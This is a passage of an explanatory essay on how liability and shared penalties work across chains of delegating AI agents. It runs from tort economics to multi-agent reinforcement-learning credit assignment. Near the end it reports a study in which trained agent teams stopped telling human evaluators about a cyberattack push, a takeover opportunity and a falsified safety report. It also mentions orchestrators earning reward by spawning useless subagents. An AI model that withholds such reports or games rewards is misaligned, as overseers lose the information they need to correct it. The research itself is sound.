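
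The regulator can't solve this by basing refunds on each chain's own record. A lapse would then raise an operator's expected damages by $4,500 but also raise its refund by $3,000. The net cost of the lapse would be $1,500, the same as under equal shares, so the operator would skip care.

Operators could also game the refund. They could book one shipment as ten jobs and collect ten refunds, or add a company with no assets that forwards messages, collects $600 per job and never pays damages. To prevent both, a regulator would have to define a job carefully and require deposits.

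Shavell mentions that activity can also be corrected by keeping the negligence rule and taxing the activity. A tax of $300 per operator per job would raise the threshold from $2,000 to $2,300. The tax depends on the same estimate of the failure rate as the refund, but it is half the size, so a given error in the estimate does half as much damage. The drawback is that a court has to be able to tell who was careful.

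### Why partial liability can produce too many handoffs

Penalties can also affect how many pieces a task is divided into. Hoshino's *The Price of Over-Delegation* models this for language-model agents. A regulator first sets the share of liability, γ, that developers bear, and the developers then decide where to split a sequential workflow. Each handoff can lose context, make audits more expensive and blur responsibility, and some of the harm falls on people other than the developers.

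For every share above zero, up to 100%, the developers' choices form an exact potential game. This means that when one developer alone changes its choice, a single function changes by exactly as much as that developer's payoff. Any set of choices that maximises this function is an equilibrium, which makes the game easier to solve. If the number of handoffs can vary continuously, the model has a unique interior equilibrium.

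Hoshino proves that whenever developers bear less than the full cost of handoffs, they use more of them than is best for society. To see why, suppose each handoff costs $400 in total, and the first four would save the developers $1,000, $600, $300 and $150. (These figures are invented.)

| Share of handoff costs that developers bear | Handoffs they choose | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | $800 |
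| 50% | 3 | $700 |
| 25% | 4 | $450 |

At 50%, the third handoff costs the developers $200 and saves them $300, so they add it even though its total cost is $400. In Hoshino's model, the formula for the resulting loss doesn't depend on workflow size, agent productivity or the scale of handoff costs, so more productive agents wouldn't remove the problem.

Making developers bear the full cost would remove the loss, but enforcement costs money. The regulator should raise the share developers bear until the benefit of a further small increase equals the extra cost of enforcing it. Under the best policy, the remaining loss is proportional to the square of the enforcement cost, so halving that cost cuts the loss to a quarter.

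For example, suppose excess handoffs cost society $1,000 × (1 − γ)² and enforcement costs $400 × γ. The best share, γ, is then 80%, which leaves a $40 loss from excess handoffs. If enforcement becomes half as expensive, the best share rises to 90% and that loss falls to $10. Enforcement spending falls by a smaller proportion, from $320 to $180. Better records of handoffs could therefore be valuable by making enforcement less expensive, even if they made no agent more reliable.

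The theorem doesn't establish whether real chains have too many handoffs, and its direction depends on handoffs increasing harm to others. Some handoffs reduce that harm. For example, an independent checker can catch an error that would have hurt a stranger, but a developer who bears only part of that harm has too little reason to add the checker. A policy that discouraged all handoffs would make developers even less likely to add such checkers.

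The model also doesn't cover shares above 100%. Under the full-harm rule, each additional operator adds $90,000 to what the chain pays after a failure, which would give operators a reason to use too few handoffs. In the model, developers choose how to divide the work, but an agent that finds subcontractors by itself makes that choice while the job is running, and a penalty on its operator doesn't directly influence the agent.

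### When a longer route means a smaller share

Sharing a loss among everyone who took part can encourage longer chains more directly. Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation*, study supply networks in which a disruption forces one company to cancel a contract. The other party must then cancel another of its contracts, and so on until the cancellations reach the end of the network. Each company chooses which contract to cancel.

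Suppose A can cancel on B, which would end the matter, or on C, which would then cancel on D, which would cancel on E:

| Route | Total loss | A pays if everyone on the route shares equally | A pays if all five companies always pay a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | $60,000 | $30,000 | $12,000 |
| A, C, D, E | $80,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 |

If the companies on the chosen route share the loss, A picks the longer route, which does $20,000 more damage but has more companies to pay for it. If every company always pays a fixed fraction of the total loss, A picks the shorter route. An agent choosing between subcontractors could be similarly tempted to choose the route with more parties to share the blame.

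Gudmundsson and colleagues set four conditions for a good rule. The companies should choose the cheapest routes, payments should depend only on losses that actually happened, no pair of companies should gain when one of them deviates, and payments should scale with the losses. They prove that the only rules satisfying all four charge each company a fixed fraction of the total loss, so nobody has to work out who caused which part. They suggest basing each company's fraction on how many of the possible routes it belongs to.

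This is consistent with Holmstrom's proof that exact division can't secure efficient effort, because choosing a route costs A nothing in this model. Even a small share of the loss therefore makes A prefer the cheaper route. If the shorter route required $5,000 of extra work from A, A wouldn't choose it to save $4,000 in damages.

Fixed fractions also make C, D and E pay for a cancellation that never reached them. Members of a stable supply network might agree to that in advance, because each benefits when the others choose well. Companies whose agents meet on an open network have no such agreement and no fixed list of members to share the loss.

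### Bringing the work into one company

A, B and C could avoid the problem of sharing a penalty by merging. Under ordinary strict liability, the merged company would pay $90,000 once after a failure. A lapse at any step would cost it $4,500 in expected damages, so it would take care at all three steps and make $600 per job. Merging would be worthwhile if it added less than $600 to the cost of each job. The company would still have to make its own staff careful, but a manager can inspect their work more easily than a court can.

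Without merging, an operator can be more selective about whom its agent hires. Tomašev and colleagues describe four options for an agent with a task: do it alone, give it to a subagent whose abilities it knows fully, use an outside agent it already trusts, or try a new one. Penalizing A for its subcontractors' lapses pushes it towards the first two. Those are sometimes good choices, but favoring them makes it harder for a better newcomer to get work.

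*Redrawing the AI Map* reaches a similar conclusion about company boundaries. AI orchestrators make it cheaper to combine services from different companies, which should lead companies to outsource more of their work. But work that needs evidence, review, sign-off or a clearly responsible party may stay under one company's control, even when it would be technically easy to divide.

A large platform could also block outside agents. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a platform that decides whether users may let agents operate their accounts. If the platform can refuse at will, users and agent developers invest too little, because it could shut them out afterwards. If it can't refuse, some of the security and privacy risks fall on other people. Zhang and Xu propose requiring platforms to admit agents that pass a certification test and letting them refuse the rest. A platform that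 had to help pay for agents' mistakes would have another reason to refuse them, though the model isn't about shared penalties.

### Indemnity contracts

An indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's liability, can fix the incentives in the freight chain, depending on what triggers it. Suppose the law divides the loss equally and C promises to cover A and B whatever the cause. C has the whole $90,000 at stake and takes care, but A and B have nothing to lose and don't, so the chain fails 11% of the time.

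Suppose instead that all three operators agree that whoever lapses will cover the others' shares of the loss, and that they will split the loss equally if nobody lapses. A careful operator expects to spend $2,000 on care and $300 on damages. If it alone lapses, it expects to pay $5,400, as it would under negligence. Each operator therefore does better by taking care, whatever the other two do, and the chain forms whenever each earns more than $2,300. The contract leads to the right levels of both care and activity without a regulator or a refund.

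An indemnity between operators works only if they sign it before the job starts, can prove which of them was at fault, and can collect the money. Srinivasan (2026) describes a chain in which company X's agent hands work to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's, and no human chose the combination. In that case, nobody at X would have negotiated an indemnity with Z.

Linked contracts could fill part of this gap. Y could indemnify X, and Z could indemnify Y, on standard terms that each agent's operator publishes in advance. But if Y went bankrupt, X might have no way to enforce Z's promise to Y. The victim could also still collect from X if X was liable, because an indemnity only determines which of the companies that signed it bears the cost.

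### Moving the risky work to a small company

A company can escape a penalty by leaving the risky task to a business that can't pay. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied this in industries whose workers might fall ill many years after exposure to a hazard. Damages can be very large, and the delay gives a company time to make sure little money is left when the claims arrive. Rausser describes two ways to shift the risk to a business with too little money to pay for an accident. The company can put the hazardous process in a separate subsidiary, or it can stop doing the process itself and buy from an outside supplier.

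Ringleb and Wiggins found that more new small firms entered hazardous industries in the United States between 1967 and 1980 as liability increased. They took this as a sign that larger companies were spinning off dangerous work. However, new firms can also enter for ordinary market reasons when liability raises their competitors' costs, so the finding doesn't establish that anyone was evading damages.

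*Accidents Waiting to Happen* found a more limited effect. It compared toxic releases across US states and over time as states changed their liability rules for polluters. It found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, after allowing for the possibility that a state's pollution record influences its choice of rule. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but there weren't necessarily more of them.

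Giving the riskiest jobs to existing small companies would be harder to detect in delegation chains, because it looks just like hiring specialists. Setting up a new company to run an agent is also cheap compared with building a chemical plant. But a failed shipment shows up within days, so the long delay that helped industrial companies avoid paying would matter mainly for hidden harms such as data leaks.

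The full-harm rule makes this kind of evasion more attractive. Solvent operators refuse the freight work at $2,500 per job because the penalty is too high, but three companies with no assets would accept it because they couldn't pay the penalty. They would take no care and keep all the revenue. The chain would fail 16% of the time and cause $14,400 of expected harm per job to earn $7,500. Society would be $6,900 per job worse off than with no chain.

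Joint liability discourages companies from delegating work to firms that can't pay penalties, as long as one company with assets stays in the chain. If every wealthy company can leave, penalties can be collected only through deposits, compulsory insurance or liability for the owners.

### Passing liability on through prices

Even a company that can pay may not bear the final cost. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. The provider first decides how much to spend on the model's safety. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, and the agencies decide how much to spend on further safety training before they compete for customers.

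In the main model, only the agencies pay for accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because agencies will pay more for a safer AI model. But it may invest too little, since it receives only part of the benefit through its fees.

Tsoy then considers what happens if the law moves part of the agencies' liability to the provider. Suppose 1,000 conversations cost an agency $10 in fees and $3 in expected accident costs. If the provider becomes responsible for $1 of the $3, it raises the fee to $11. The agency still pays $13 in total, the provider makes the same profit, and neither changes what it spends on safety. This happens because the two companies bargain over the total gain from working together, and moving a dollar of cost from one to the other doesn't change that total.

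Adding new liability is different, because it makes accidents more expensive for the two companies together. In Tsoy's model, the incentive to invest in safety depends on the product of the margin left after unavoidable costs and the accident costs that safety work can reduce. Suppose a new liability raises the reducible costs by 10%. If it also cuts the margin by 2%, the incentive rises by about 8% (1.10 × 0.98 = 1.078). If it instead cuts the margin by 20%, because most of the new liability is for accidents that nobody can prevent, the companies sell less and have less to gain from safety, so the incentive falls by 12% (1.10 × 0.80 = 0.88).

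Several assumptions lie behind the result that splitting an existing liability changes only the fee:

- The fee depends on how much text the model processes.
- The provider and each business negotiate the business's safety spending together with the fee.
- The businesses are alike, and the accidents are small ones, not catastrophes.
- There is one provider, though Tsoy argues that competition between providers would lower fees without changing safety investment.

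The assumption about negotiating safety spending matters most for delegation chains. It explains why the division of a loss doesn't matter in this model but made A, B and C careless in the freight example. If the three operators could require care in their contracts and verify it, they would all take care however the law divided the $90,000. Where A has no contract with C, or can't see how careful C is, they can't set a fee that ensures C takes care.

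The result also doesn't apply to damages that nobody would otherwise have paid. If a travel agency is too poor to pay damages, making the provider pay them adds a new cost for the two companies together. A switch from several to joint liability often adds such a cost. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* points out that a victim's claim is worth at least as much under joint liability, and usually more. In Tsoy's model, the switch could therefore raise or lower safety spending, depending on how many of the accidents are preventable.

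A company that gives its model away has no fee it can raise to cover expected penalties, so it may restrict how people use the model or stop releasing it. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn that regulation could similarly lead a model's original developers to restrict too tightly what others may do with it. Regulating the companies that modify the model also has drawbacks, because there are many of them and rules tend to burden small companies most. Williams and colleagues recommend starting with the original developers and adding duties for the companies that modify the model only where those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

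## How does a learning agent respond to a penalty it shares?

The penalties discussed so far fall on operators, who can read a contract, estimate a risk and decide what to do before anything goes wrong. A developer can also penalise agents during training, through a shared reward that falls for the whole team when a job fails. Unlike an operator, which may take too little care because it pays only part of the loss, an agent in training can receive the whole loss as its score. But a single low score gives little information about whether that agent caused the failure.

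Reinforcement learning makes an agent's actions more likely after a high score and less likely after a low one. To train a language model this way, developers often have it attempt the same task several times. The training procedure then slightly raises the probability of each word in the attempts that scored above the group's average and slightly lowers it in those that scored below.

After a failed freight job, a developer can give A's, B's and C's agents a training score of −90,000 each, because scores aren't money and don't have to add up to the loss. This applies the full-harm rule at no cost to the operators. If each score also subtracts the $2,000 an agent spends on care, a lapse lowers that agent's average score by 2,500 (4,500 − 2,000), so care is the better choice. If the developer instead split the loss equally among the scores, the agents would learn to skip care, as the operators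 did.

### How many jobs it takes to notice a lapse

Even an agent scored on the whole loss needs a lot of experience to learn from that score. Suppose B's agent is careful on only some jobs, while the other two agents are always careful. The chain fails on 1% of the jobs where B's agent is careful and 6% of the jobs where it isn't. The other 94% of its careless jobs succeed, and they score higher than its careful ones because it saved the $2,000 that care costs.

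A standard formula gives the number of jobs it takes to tell two failure rates apart:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of jobs done with care and also the number done without it. The failure rates with and without care are p₁ and p₂. The value 1.96 keeps the chance of seeing a difference that doesn't exist at or below 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

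| The other agents | Failure rate with care | Failure rate without care | Jobs per option to detect that a lapse causes failures | Jobs per option to detect that care is worth $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, both careful | 1% | 6% | 210 | 670 |
| Two, both careless | 11% | 16% | 730 | 2,360 |
| Nine, all careless | 46% | 51% | 1,560 | 5,070 |

A lapse by B's agent does the same damage in every row, but it is harder to detect when the others are careless because their failures also lower the score. The numbers in the last column are larger because the agent has to detect a difference of $2,500 in its average score instead of $4,500.

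The training has to happen in simulation because a real freight chain couldn't afford to learn this way. With two careless partners, 730 jobs of each kind would include about 200 failures and cost nearly $18 million.

The training procedure shifts the agent's behaviour a little after each batch of jobs, without testing for significance, and the shifts in the wrong direction cancel out if there are enough batches. The figures therefore measure how weak the signal is, not when training would finish. They also assume that the other agents stay the same. If all three learn at once, the failure rate changes while B's agent is still learning from it.

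### Why larger teams can learn more slowly

Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that when a team of agents learns only from a shared reward, the number of trials it needs grows, in the worst case, roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

Their proof uses a very simple task. Each of n agents chooses between two actions, one right and one wrong, and the shared reward is the fraction of agents that chose correctly. There are only n + 1 possible rewards, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)^m different records. What the team finally does depends on its record, so it can't end up with more than (n + 1)^m different plans. But there are 2^n possible combinations of right actions. If m is too small, the team has no plan that comes close to most of them. To get within 5% of the best result, the number of trials must be at least:

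m ≥ (0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1)

Bagnell and Ng give the example of 100,000 traffic lights that learn from one daily measure of traffic, which they say may need on the order of 100,000 days. That estimate leaves out the logarithm in their formula. With it, the formula only guarantees that learning takes at least about 2,800 days. For a chain of three agents, the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no minimum. The theorem is relevant mainly to very large teams. A short chain's problem is the randomness of rare failures, which the proof leaves out.

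If each agent sees its own reward, the number of trials needed can grow only with the logarithm of n, because every agent learns something about its own action from each trial. Doubling the team then adds a fixed number of trials. The result assumes that each agent directly affects only a few others and that the trials cover all the situations that matter. Although agents that used only their own rewards learned much faster in one of Bagnell and Ng's demonstrations, they had no guarantee of reaching the best result for the team.

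In a delegation chain, the harm appears at the end, so there may be no individual reward for each agent to learn from. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to calculate one from the team's result.

### Lazy agents and four older remedies

Under a shared reward, a lazy agent contributes little but gets the same score as the teammates who do the work. In 2018, Sunehag and colleagues described one way this happens. Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's experiments tend to interfere with the first agent and lower the team's score, so the second agent learns to stop experimenting.

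Their remedy was value decomposition. It assumes that the team's expected score is a sum of one term per agent:

Q_total = Q_A + Q_B + Q_C

The procedure adjusts the three terms until their sum predicts the team's score, and each agent then picks the action that maximizes its own term. This works perfectly when each lapse adds 5 points of risk whatever the others do, but badly when one careful agent is enough. In that case, if all eight combinations of careful and careless agents are equally common in training, the best-fitting sum assigns each lapse 3.75 points, or $3,375. Each agent then spends $2,000 on checking, although two of the three checks add nothing. A later method, QMIX, lets the terms combine in more complicated ways, but it still can't represent an action that is worth taking only if nobody else takes it.

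The difference reward is older, and dates from work by Wolpert and Tumer around 2001. Agent i's score is:

D_i = G(what everyone did) − G(the same, but with agent i's action replaced by a default)

G is the team's score. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so an action raises D_i exactly when it raises the team's score. Subtracting that term removes most of the noise from the other agents. In a simulator, a developer can replay a job with the same random events and change only whether B's agent took care. If the lapse made no difference, the harm is the same in both versions. About 32 careless jobs are then enough for an 80% chance of catching at least one failure that B's agent caused, whether or not its partners are careful. Without replays, detecting the effect alone took 210 or 730 jobs of each kind.

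COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) doesn't need a default. During training, a second model, called a critic, uses all the agents' actions to estimate the team's score for each action an agent could have taken. COMA then takes the estimate for the agent's actual action and subtracts the average across its options, weighted by how often it currently chooses each one. If B's agent lapses half the time and the others are careful, the critic should estimate −$5,400 for a lapse and −$2,900 for care (including its cost). The average is −$4,150, so a lapse scores −$1,250 and care scores +$1,250. However, the critic has to learn those estimates from the same rare failures.

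The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides the team's result exactly. Start with a fully careful team, introduce the lapses one at a time and note how much each one adds to the harm. An agent's share is the average of what its lapse adds over every possible order. These are the average scores per job when all three agents lapse, counting only the harm:

| | One careful agent is enough | All must be careful | Each lapse adds its own harm |
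|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward (the default is care) | −$13,500 | $0 | −$4,500 |
| Shapley share | −$4,500 | −$4,500 | −$4,500 |

If all three agents must be careful to prevent the harm, the difference reward gives them no reason to improve, because the harm still happens when only one corrects its lapse. The Shapley share charges each agent $4,500, which is enough to make all three careful. But the Shapley share can be too small when one careful agent is enough. If checking cost $5,000, one check would still prevent $13,500 of harm, but no agent would pay for it to avoid a $4,500 charge. The difference reward is large enough in that case, though it may lead all three agents to start checking at once.

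Exact Shapley shares also take far more computation as the number of agents grows. Three agents have 8 combinations of lapses, nine have 512, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰, so practical systems estimate the shares from a sample of combinations.

### How far the difference reward resembles a legal rule

With care as the default, the difference reward charges B's agent the same average amount as the marginal-harm rule charges B, $4,500 per job. A court can't replay the job, so it charges B $75,000 for each of the 6% of jobs that fail. A simulator can replay it, so it charges the agent $90,000 for each of the 5% of jobs that fail because of the agent's lapse.

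The choice of default matters much less in training than in court, where the default is the care the law requires and determines how much money B owes. In training, a different default changes the agent's score by the same amount whatever the agent does, so the best action stays the same.

A bigger difference is that an operator can respond to a rule before ever paying a penalty. B can read the marginal-harm rule, compare $4,500 with $2,000 and take care from the first job. A learning agent becomes careful only after it has failed, or watched simulated failures, many times. Failures then become rare, so its new experience contains little to stop it from drifting back into carelessness.

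The agents may also share an owner, which removes many of the difficulties courts face. One developer can replay jobs, read every log and give out scores that don't sum to a fixed total. No agent can go bankrupt or refuse the job because its expected score is too low. If A, B and C are separate companies, each can usually train only its own agent, which learns with the other two agents as part of its environment.

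### Should every agent bear the same penalty?

Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, tested unequal shares directly. Their agents each have their own reward but share a limit on some cost, such as electricity use. The procedure raises a common penalty rate when the cost is over the limit and lowers it when it is under. Agent i's score is:

own reward − N × penalty rate × agent i's share × shared cost

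N is the number of agents and the shares add up to one, so with equal shares every agent faces the full penalty rate. The new method, LiRA, learns the shares. It runs a few trial training updates with the current shares, estimates how changing them would affect the agents' total reward, adjusts them and then resumes the real training.

| Task | Agents | Total reward, equal shares | Total reward, learned shares |
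|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling buildings | 3 | −16,870 | −14,510 |
| Managing stock | 400 | −596.3 million | −591.4 million |
| Harvesting a common resource | 7 | 42.7 | 50.3 |
| Driving | 4 | 49.7 | 64.3 |

In the first task, LiRA put about 39% of the penalty on each of two buildings that were too cold and 22% on one that was too warm. This split makes sense because the cold buildings could both save electricity and become more comfortable. A sensible owner would have turned down the cooling without any penalty. The agents hadn't yet learned to, so a larger penalty helped them find a change that was already in their own interest, a use that penalties don't have in the theory of tort law.

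The evidence for unequal shares is promising but weak. Each average comes from three training runs (six for driving), and in every task the gain is smaller than the standard deviation of the equal-share runs. The buildings result also depends on LiRA's settings, since three of the six variations Cao and colleagues tried did worse than equal shares.

### A reasoning agent that stopped reasoning

Lazy agents also appear in teams of language models. Zhang, Li and colleagues studied ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns on a maths problem, in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025). A planning agent breaks the problem down and comments on progress, while a reasoning agent does the calculations. Both use the same model with different instructions. Every turn gets the same score, which depends only on the final answer.

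One problem was to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planning agent accounted for the two Ls but not the two Es, so it calculated 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent returned a blank, then gave 2,520 as the final answer.

The researchers measured a step's influence by hiding it from the model and checking how much the model's predictions for the next step changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero while the planning agent's grew. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, went from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after. Telling the reasoning agent never to give trivial answers raised accuracy to 75.6%. These differences amount to a few problems, so the change in influence is the stronger evidence.

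Zhang and colleagues attribute the laziness to ReMA's training formula, not to agents saving effort. The formula divides each attempt's effect by its number of turns, so that long attempts don't dominate. If two attempts both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in five, each turn of the short one gets a weight of 1/2 and each turn of the long one gets 1/5, so training favours the short attempt. Early in training, attempts with a lazy agent had fewer turns, so the formula accidentally reinforced laziness.

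Zhang and colleagues write that when a short attempt and a longer one both fail, the short one is also penalised less. Their formula implies the opposite, because it divides the short attempt's penalty by a smaller number, which makes the penalty larger. The division therefore favours short attempts that succeed and discourages short attempts that fail, so rewards for success, not penalties for failure, would make the reasoning agent lazy.

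Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, stops dividing by the number of turns. It also gives a small bonus to steps that influence the next one, averaged over similar steps in other attempts so that the result doesn't depend on one choice of words. (The printed formula for influence has its two terms in the wrong order, so it would reward steps that don't matter.) Finally, it lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earns a bonus if ignoring the old work makes a correct final answer more likely, or a wrong one less likely.

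These are average scores on seven sets of maths problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters:

| System | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, not trained | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Two agents, trained with Dr. MAMR | 58.4% | 62.5% |

ReMA's shared score did help a little on average, but the pair still did worse than one agent trained alone. With Dr. MAMR, the pair did better. The researchers also removed each change in turn from the smaller model and tested it on four of the sets:

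| Version | Average on four sets |
|---|---|
| Full Dr. MAMR | 50.0% |
| Without restarts | 47.2% |
| Still dividing by the number of turns | 45.0% |
| Without the influence bonus | 43.6% |
| ReMA | 41.0% |

Correcting the formula wasn't enough by itself, since removing the influence bonus hurt results more than restoring the faulty division did. Some of the question sets are small, one with only 30 questions, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain. The models are also very old. The more lasting finding is that laziness can come from a detail of the training formula, so a developer who sees lazy agents should check the formula before concluding that they are free riding.

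### Training only the orchestrator

The simplest way to avoid dividing credit is to let only one agent learn. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains an orchestrator and treats its frozen subagents as part of the environment. The orchestrator's score depends on how well the task went, how much it cost and whether its plans were complete and workable. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) note in *Avalon-M1* that Moonshot froze the subagents of Kimi K2.5 because of instability and the difficulty of assigning credit.

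Kimi's orchestrator also gets two temporary bonuses, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* sets out:

score = task result + λ₁ × speed gained by working in parallel + λ₂ × subagents that finish

The bonuses encourage the orchestrator to try using subagents. Their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero during training because otherwise the orchestrator could earn points by starting subagents that do nothing useful.

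If only A's agent learns from the penalty, nothing improves the subagents, just as when only the orchestrator is liable. If B's and C's agents stayed careless, A's own care could reduce the freight chain's failure rate only to 11%. To do better, A's agent would have to learn to check their work or hire other agents. That might be the only option when the companies are separate, since A can't retrain another company's agent.

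A single learner still has to work out which of its decisions affected the outcome. *COLLATOR* (2026) changes one field of the orchestrator's plan, such as how powerful a model to use for one step, and compares the result with the original plan's. This applies the difference reward to parts of a plan instead of to agents.

### Giving each subagent its own score

Other developers train the whole team but adjust the shared score. In an example from *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), two members of a team report the same correct finding and a third makes only wrong claims. Three rules treat them differently:

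| Rule | The two members with the finding | The member with only wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Own success | Each gets full credit for the same finding | No credit for the others' finding |
| Team reward | The team's score | The same score |
| Shapley credit | They split the credit | Pays for its own wrong claims |

Under the team reward, the third member learns that its claims were good. In a large enough sample, those claims would usually be associated with worse results, but the member can learn this only if its training contains enough of those cases.

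*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes several more. SHARP combines the team's score with sampled Shapley shares and a score for using tools well. Its reported average improvement over other multi-agent methods is 14.1%. Dr. MAS keeps the shared score but compares each agent's results with that agent's own average instead of the whole team's. This matters when agents do very different jobs, because a score that is ordinary for one may look very good or bad for another. Dr. MAS gained 5.6 points on maths problems, and its training stayed stable where the standard method broke down. According to the survey, the methods should not be ranked by these figures, because each study used its own tasks and models.

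Methods based on "what if" questions are also harder to use with language models because the original conditions may not be repeatable. A simulated freight job can run twice with the same random events, but a website may change between visits, and a person may reply differently the second time. Some methods therefore have a language model estimate what would have happened without an agent's contribution. C3, for example, subtracts that estimated result from the real one. This resembles the difference reward, but the score is only as good as the model's estimate. *From Delegation to Coordination* instead judges only whether a subagent's report contained useful evidence. That is easier to assess, but a useful report may not have affected the answer.

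The survey of orchestration traces also found that academic studies typically use 10 to 100 steps, while Kimi K2.5, among the largest commercial systems, reportedly handles up to 1,500. In a run that long, one message pointing out a fatal flaw can keep the run from failing, but a shared score gives that message no more credit than a routine one. Results from short runs may therefore make credit assignment look easier than it is.

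### When one score for everybody is enough

Methods designed to assign credit may not always be necessary. *s³* (2026) calls training agents independently on a shared reward "a strong baseline". Studies from 2020 and 2022 found that this approach matched credit-assignment methods in StarCraft, a video game that researchers often use to test teams of agents.

Zarov and colleagues tested this with language models. In Avalon-M1-Mini, one model plays both a chief executive and up to eight specialists the executive hires. They share files and a message board, and every word any of them writes receives credit or blame for the same team result. Over 200 training updates, the average score on 16 sets of test tasks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

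The agents didn't become lazy in any obvious way. The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%, and the share with at least one review of a colleague's work rose from 40% to 67%. All the roles use the same model, so what it learns in one role can change how it behaves in the others. The developers also penalised teams that hired fewer specialists than they were allowed, so the shared result wasn't the model's only incentive to use its team.

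The noise remained, and the developers overcame it by using a lot of data. Each update used at least 200 groups of 16 attempts (3,200 attempts), and later updates used up to 900 groups. That many freight jobs would easily reveal one agent's lapse, but Avalon's attempts covered many kinds of task and sometimes ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words). Zarov and colleagues think even larger batches would have helped. They also doubt that the method alone would work for hundreds of agents.

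The trained team of up to nine beat the same model working alone on 12 of the 16 sets and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16. A single agent allowed to write as much as the team achieved about four-fifths of that gain. The team's main advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the time. The study did not test a version that scored agents individually, so it shows that a shared score can work but not whether it works as well as the alternatives.

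Training on a shared score also didn't make the model cooperative in general. Zarov and colleagues had versions of it from different stages of training play a game in which players contribute to a common fund. When players couldn't punish each other, the version trained for 100 updates contributed an average of 81% of what it had, the version trained for 150 contributed 31%, and the final version contributed about half. When they could, every version contributed between 94% and 97%. These agents responded strongly to a penalty from their teammates, unlike those in the earlier experiment where the option to punish slightly lowered contributions.

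Some versions also became less likely to report problems to people. In one test, other agents pressed the model to join a cyberattack that would help complete a task. It never did, but the share of runs in which an agent told the human evaluators fell from 77% after 50 updates to zero by the end. Reporting also fell in a test where agents could take control from a human committee. In a third test, about a falsified safety report, it fell and then mostly recovered. The decline may be because the shared score never rewarded telling anyone outside the team. However, the study had no similar model trained to work alone for comparison, so the decline may have another cause. If the first explanation is right, developers who want an agent to report a teammate's lapse will have to reward reporting separately.

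## Can shared penalties teach agents to do too little?

A heavy shared penalty can make agents avoid work that they could do well together. Early in training, an agent's partners still act almost at random, so work that depends on them often goes wrong and lowers the agent's score. The agent learns to avoid such work and may keep avoiding it after its partners become reliable.

### The penalty game

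*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) reduces this problem to a small game. Two agents each choose one of three actions without seeing the other's choice, and both get the same score. They score 10 if they choose the same outer action and 2 if they both choose the middle one. If they choose opposite outer actions, they receive a penalty, k. Every other combination scores 0.

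In the freight chain, suppose A's and B's agents fill in separate parts of a customs form. Each can enter weights in kilograms or pounds, or hand the job to a person. If they use different units, customs seizes the goods.

| | B's agent uses kilograms | B's agent calls a person | B's agent uses pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's agent uses kilograms | 10 | 0 | k |
| A's agent calls a person | 0 | 2 | 0 |
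| A's agent uses pounds | k | 0 | 10 |

If an agent's partner picks each option a third of the time, using kilograms scores (10 + 0 + k) / 3 on average, and calling a person scores (0 + 2 + 0) / 3, or 0.67. Once k is below −8, calling a person has the higher average, even though agreeing on a unit would score five times as much as both agents calling a person.

The larger the penalty, the more reliable the partner must be for kilograms to be the better choice. The last column assumes the partner splits its remaining choices equally between the other two options.

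| Penalty k | Average score for kilograms, random partner | Average score for calling a person, random partner | How often the partner must use kilograms before kilograms is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 9% |
| −8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 33% |
| −10 | 0 | 0.67 | 37.5% |
| −100 | −30 | 0.67 | 84% |

With a large penalty, both agents therefore start calling a person more often. That makes calling a person an even better choice for each, because it scores 2 when both do it, while using kilograms alone scores 0.

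Letting the agents see each other's actions helps little. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that learned the score for every combination of actions. Such an agent can learn that matching on kilograms scores 10, but it still weights that score by its estimate of how often its partner will use kilograms.

In *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat ran the game 3,000 times with a penalty of −100, and ordinary learners still reached one of the two best outcomes 64% of the time. Claus and Boutilier therefore overstated the effect when they wrote that this penalty made the poor result virtually certain. How the agents explore matters a lot, as does the size of the penalty.

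### Relative overgeneralization

Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralization. An agent prefers an action that does reasonably well with almost any partner over one that does very well with the right partner. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, give an example without any negative scores:

| | Partner chooses a | Partner chooses b | Partner chooses c | Average |
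|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Agent chooses b | 0 | 5 | 6 | 3.7 |
| Agent chooses c | 0 | 6 | 7 | 4.3 |

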